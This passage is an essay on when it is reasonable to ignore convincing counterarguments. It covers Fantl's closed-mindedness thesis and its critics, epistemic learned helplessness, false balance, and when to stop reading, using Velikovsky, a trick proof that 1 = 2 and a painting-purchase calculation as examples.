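3. If an argument is misleading, that is normally a decisive reason not to move towards its conclusion.

It follows that anyone who knows that an argument is misleading should disregard it. They might still discuss it with a closed mind, perhaps to correct a simple mistake in front of an audience. But Fantl warns that this easily becomes deceptive if they hide that nothing will change their mind, and condescending if they admit it.

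The first step is the most controversial. Fantl supports it with the case of a murderer who learns that somebody else's fingerprints are on the weapon. The murderer can't explain the fingerprints, and they might convince a jury, but the murderer still knows who did it.

Most people have no such memory to rely on in a public controversy, so Fantl also argues that a good counterargument counts for less when it is unsurprising. Clever people have a motive to argue against any controversial claim, and some of them will use methods that a layperson can't assess, so a layperson should expect to meet arguments they can't fault, even against true claims. Doug's report was a surprise, but nobody should be surprised that Holocaust deniers have an argument that a non-historian can't immediately answer. Kelly makes the related point that when you can't find the flaw in an argument, the best explanation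 may be your own limitations, so keeping your view can be a form of modesty.

#### A proof that 1 = 2

Fantl mentions trick proofs that 1 = 0. A well-known one for 1 = 2 starts by letting a and b be the same number, other than zero:

a² = ab

a² − b² = ab − b²

(a + b)(a − b) = b(a − b)

a + b = b

2b = b

2 = 1

Someone who has forgotten their school algebra may find nothing wrong with this proof. (The fourth line comes from dividing both sides by a − b, which is zero.) They still know that 1 is not 2, because they have been counting things all their lives. Suppose they think there is a one-in-a-billion chance that 1 = 2, and they miss the error in only 1 false proof in 100. The likelihood ratio is then at most 100, so the probability that 1 = 2 rises to at most about one in ten million.

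#### A skilled defender of a fringe history

Suppose an admirer of Velikovsky gives a newcomer and a specialist an argument that seems flawless to both. Each is 95% sure that the standard chronology of the ancient world is right, and a sound argument would seem flawless to either of them.

| Listener | Chance that a misleading argument would seem flawless to them | Confidence in the standard chronology afterwards |
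|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | 80% | 94% |
| Specialist | 5% | 49% |

The newcomer is right to stay almost as confident after hearing the counterargument, while the specialist should become much less confident. Fantl also concludes that lacking expertise can help people keep knowledge that an expert would lose.

The newcomer's 95% is an assumption in the table, though. Someone who knows that 1 is not 2 has plenty of evidence of their own, but a newcomer to ancient history has hardly any and is confident mainly because historians are.

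### What critics say

A review of *The Limitations of the Open Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that if newcomers can't judge the arguments against their view, they probably can't judge the arguments for it either. Fantl answers that a person may understand one kind of evidence and not another. For example, someone with a lifetime's experience of a world without psychic powers may be unable to assess a statistical analysis that seems to prove such powers exist. The reviewer replies that the evidence a person understands may not be representative, so someone who knows there is a lot they can't assess, and doesn't know what the experts make of it, should suspend judgment.

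The reviewer thinks expert agreement explains the cases that Fantl gets right. For example, the logician Graham Priest argues that some contradictions are true. Most people couldn't find a flaw in his argument, but they can reasonably reject its conclusion because they believe most logicians do find one. The reviewer thinks people who knew nothing about other logicians' opinions would no longer know that contradictions are never true.

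In another of the reviewer's examples, a novice and an expert agree about something, and then both find the same counterargument flawless. The expert loses their knowledge, but the reviewer says that on Fantl's view the novice seems to keep theirs, even after watching the expert give up. Fantl accepts that a novice who learns of the expert's failure may lose their knowledge too, because that failure is further evidence. In the table, a newcomer who learns that the specialist is stumped should also drop to about 49%.

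Nathan Ballantyne, another critic, suggested that amateurs should lower their confidence even without hearing from an expert, because an expert who found the argument flawless would have to lower theirs. Fantl replies that an amateur can presume that an expert would find the flaw. Fantl's reply is more convincing, because when newcomers fall for misleading arguments 80% of the time, a newcomer's failure to find a flaw is very weak evidence of whether a specialist would find one.

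The most damaging objection concerns evidence people haven't heard yet. Fantl agrees that viewers would lose their knowledge that George Washington was the first US president if many historians denied it on television. But his principle seems to imply that viewers should change the channel if they hear such a programme is coming up, since they still know the testimony will be misleading. The reviewer calls this "ostrich epistemology".

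The principle is also easy to misuse, because people who are wrong often think they know. Fantl compares it to the rule that a gun is safe to shoot if it is empty, which is true even though people who wrongly believe their gun is empty may kill someone. But a gun owner can check by looking in the chamber, while the obvious way for a confident reader of Velikovsky to check is to read the critics. People who follow the principle will skip that if they think they already know the answer. Fantl says his book is not a complete guide to what to believe, because it doesn't explain how to tell when you know something. He opens it with a passage in which Bertrand Russell says that people are almost always less open-minded than they should be.

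### Epistemic learned helplessness

In his Slate Star Codex post about Velikovsky, Alexander describes a reader who shouldn't respond to convincing arguments at all. He calls not responding to them "epistemic learned helplessness", after the psychologists' term for giving up when nothing you do seems to make a difference.

After several rounds of rebuttals and replies, Alexander got out of this cycle by reading other cranks. They variously explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation, or giant waves from a meteor strike. These theories contradicted one another, so most of them had to be false, yet all seemed practically proven. Alexander concluded that he was gullible about ancient history.

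If false arguments convince a reader as often as true ones do, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and the reader should keep their prior. Few people are this bad at judging arguments, but the ratio is at most 1 divided by the share of false arguments that convince them. A reader who is convinced by four false arguments in five has a ratio of at most 1.25. People can roughly estimate their own share by reading several incompatible theories about the same subject and counting how many seem right.

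This reasoning doesn't justify protecting whichever side you heard first. Suppose a reader gives Velikovsky a 5% chance of being right, reads *Ages in Chaos*, and goes up to 90%. The reader then finds the critics convincing too, but remembers that clever people can make anything sound true, and stays at 90%. Velikovsky was also clever, so the same doubt applies to his book. If this reader can't tell good arguments about ancient history from bad ones, the book was no more informative than the rebuttal, and the reader should return to 5%.

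That 5% has to come from something other than the arguments, such as how rarely outsiders overturn a whole field or what specialists think. Alexander, for example, defers to professors of archaeology. Deferring to specialists works better in some fields than in others. The political experts Tetlock studied often struggled to beat chance, so their agreement that a coup was coming would be weak evidence. Specialists may also agree because the same hidden failure affects them all. A layperson who can't follow a field's arguments can at least ask whether its claims face tests they could fail.

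Alexander goes too far when he says he would refuse to admit "even the slightest possibility" that someone with a good argument about the Bronze Age was right. If the argument has a likelihood ratio of 1, a claim that had a 5% chance of being true before the argument still has a 5% chance after it.

He limits this policy mostly to subjects that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. He also defends doctors who ignore exciting new studies, because if half or more of medical studies are wrong, it makes sense to wait for the organisations that review them. But he sees a drawback if everyone behaves like this. People who follow strange arguments are more likely to become cranks, but they are also the only ones who can find out that something everybody believes is false.

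### Evidence you know about but haven't read

Ballantyne has also written about evidence that people know exists but haven't examined. In an example that Fantl quotes, someone thought carefully about government spending and economic growth fifteen years ago and reached a view, then got busy with a job and a family. An internet search now turns up hundreds of relevant books and articles, some of which challenge that view. The old reasons still seem right to them, but Ballantyne thinks the belief is often no longer rational.

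Ballantyne allows some exceptions. A person may have grounds to distrust the evidence they haven't read, for example if a cigarette company paid for a study that found smoking harmless. Or their own evidence may be conclusive, though he thinks this is rare in controversial matters. Fantl is more optimistic, and thinks people who know the evidence only casually can still know that the Holocaust happened, despite the denial literature they haven't read.

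According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Ballantyne's 2019 book *Knowing Our Limits* also argues that people should be less confident because someone could easily have come up with a devastating objection that nobody has in fact made. Ballantyne says it isn't enough that someone could have come up with a good reply too, because people would still be reasonably unsure whether the objection or the reply would have been correct.

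People can leave most of the evidence on a question unread and still have a good idea of what it shows. Most people who know that smoking causes cancer have read almost none of the research, but they know that the scientists who have read it agree. Similarly, reading a tenth of the articles on economic growth gives someone a fair idea of what the rest contain if the articles were picked at random, but not if one side recommended them.

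You can use conservation of expected evidence to check whether you have allowed enough for what you haven't read. Suppose the person in Ballantyne's example thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the unread articles would lower their confidence to 50%. Even if they would otherwise end up certain, their average confidence after reading would be only 95%, so they can't reasonably be more than 95% sure now.

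### Hearing both sides without treating them as equal

False balance means presenting two sides as evenly matched when the evidence strongly favours one. A radio programme might invite one historian who accepts the standard chronology and one follower of Velikovsky. If 99% of specialists accept the standard view, a listener who assumes that specialists are as evenly split as the guests will be badly misled. The producer could prevent much of this by saying how many specialists hold each view.

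A reader who was 99% sure at the start and finds the two guests equally persuasive should still be 99% sure, not 50%, because their arguments cancel out.

Fantl warns that engaging with false or dangerous views in public can give them credibility, even when the person engaging never wavers. This is a good reason to turn down some debates, but it hardly applies to someone reading at home. People are also easily accused of false balance just for wanting to hear a critic. The accusation is fair only if there is some evidence, beyond the accuser's own confidence, that the sides are unequal.

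### Replies to replies

Every rebuttal can have a reply, which can itself be rebutted, so hearing the other side could go on forever. In the programming and logic debates, a single critique gave the judges nearly all the benefit, but a reader of ancient history can't assume that the first critic is right.

A reader can notice how far each new reply moves them. If their confidence goes from 90% to 60%, then 70%, then 67%, they are settling on an answer and can soon stop. If it swings from 90% to 10% and back every time, they are just agreeing with whoever spoke last. More rounds are unlikely to help, and they would do better to find out what specialists think.

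Readers who are easily swayed in this way can end up believing almost anything, depending on when they stop reading rebuttals. They may also be tempted to stop as soon as their own side has answered. It helps to choose a stopping point in advance, such as the critic's response to the author's first reply.

### When to stop reading

Good's theorem leaves out the cost of getting evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that when this cost is significant, ignoring counterevidence can be the rational choice. Another hour of reading is worthwhile if:

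chance that the hour changes your decision × average gain when it does > cost of the hour

Suppose a dealer offers a painting for $10,000. It is worth $15,000 if genuine and nothing if forged, and the buyer is 80% sure that it is genuine. Out of 1,000 paintings like this, 800 are genuine and 200 are forgeries. The buyer can spend some time reading what sceptical experts say about the painting. Each hour might turn up a serious objection, although this sometimes happens with genuine paintings too. The most telling objections are the easiest to find:

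| Hour | Forgeries with an objection | Genuine paintings with an objection | Chance that the hour changes the decision | Average gain when it does | Value of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 40 | 14% | $5,714 | $800 |
| Second | 30 | 20 | 5.8% | $4,000 | $233 |
| Third | 10 | 15 | 3.1% | $1,000 | $31 |
| Fourth | 5 | 12 | 0% | None | $0 |

In the first hour, avoiding 100 forgeries saves $1,000,000, while passing up 40 genuine paintings costs $200,000 in lost profit. The net saving is $800,000, or $800 for each of the 1,000 paintings. The later rows count only the paintings that had no objection in earlier hours.

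If the buyer's time is worth $50 an hour, they should read for two hours. If they find no objection, they should buy the painting, and will be about 91% sure that it is genuine. A fourth hour of reading would be worthless even if the buyer's time were free, because a painting with an objection found at that stage would still be 71% likely to be genuine, and buying is profitable at anything above 67%.

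Real readers have to guess these figures, and they may well underestimate the chance that an hour of reading will change their decision, because they are already too confident. They can estimate that chance from how often a good critic has persuaded them to change their mind on similar questions, rather than from how likely it feels.

Looking only one hour ahead can also make people stop too early. A buyer might spend an hour learning how experts date pigments and find out nothing about the painting, but get much more out of the next hour's reading as a result. In that case the buyer should work out the value of the two hours together.

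This rule gives much the same advice about Holocaust denial and proofs that 1 = 2 as Fantl does, because reading more about them has almost no chance of changing a sensible person's decisions. Unlike Fantl's principle, it doesn't require people to judge whether they already know the answer.

If nothing depends on a belief, the rule is to stop looking for rebuttals straight away, unless the reading is enjoyable. Someone who has just finished *Ages in Chaos* and has no decision to make about the Bronze Age needn't look up the critics, but they shouldn't then tell their friends that Velikovsky was certainly right.
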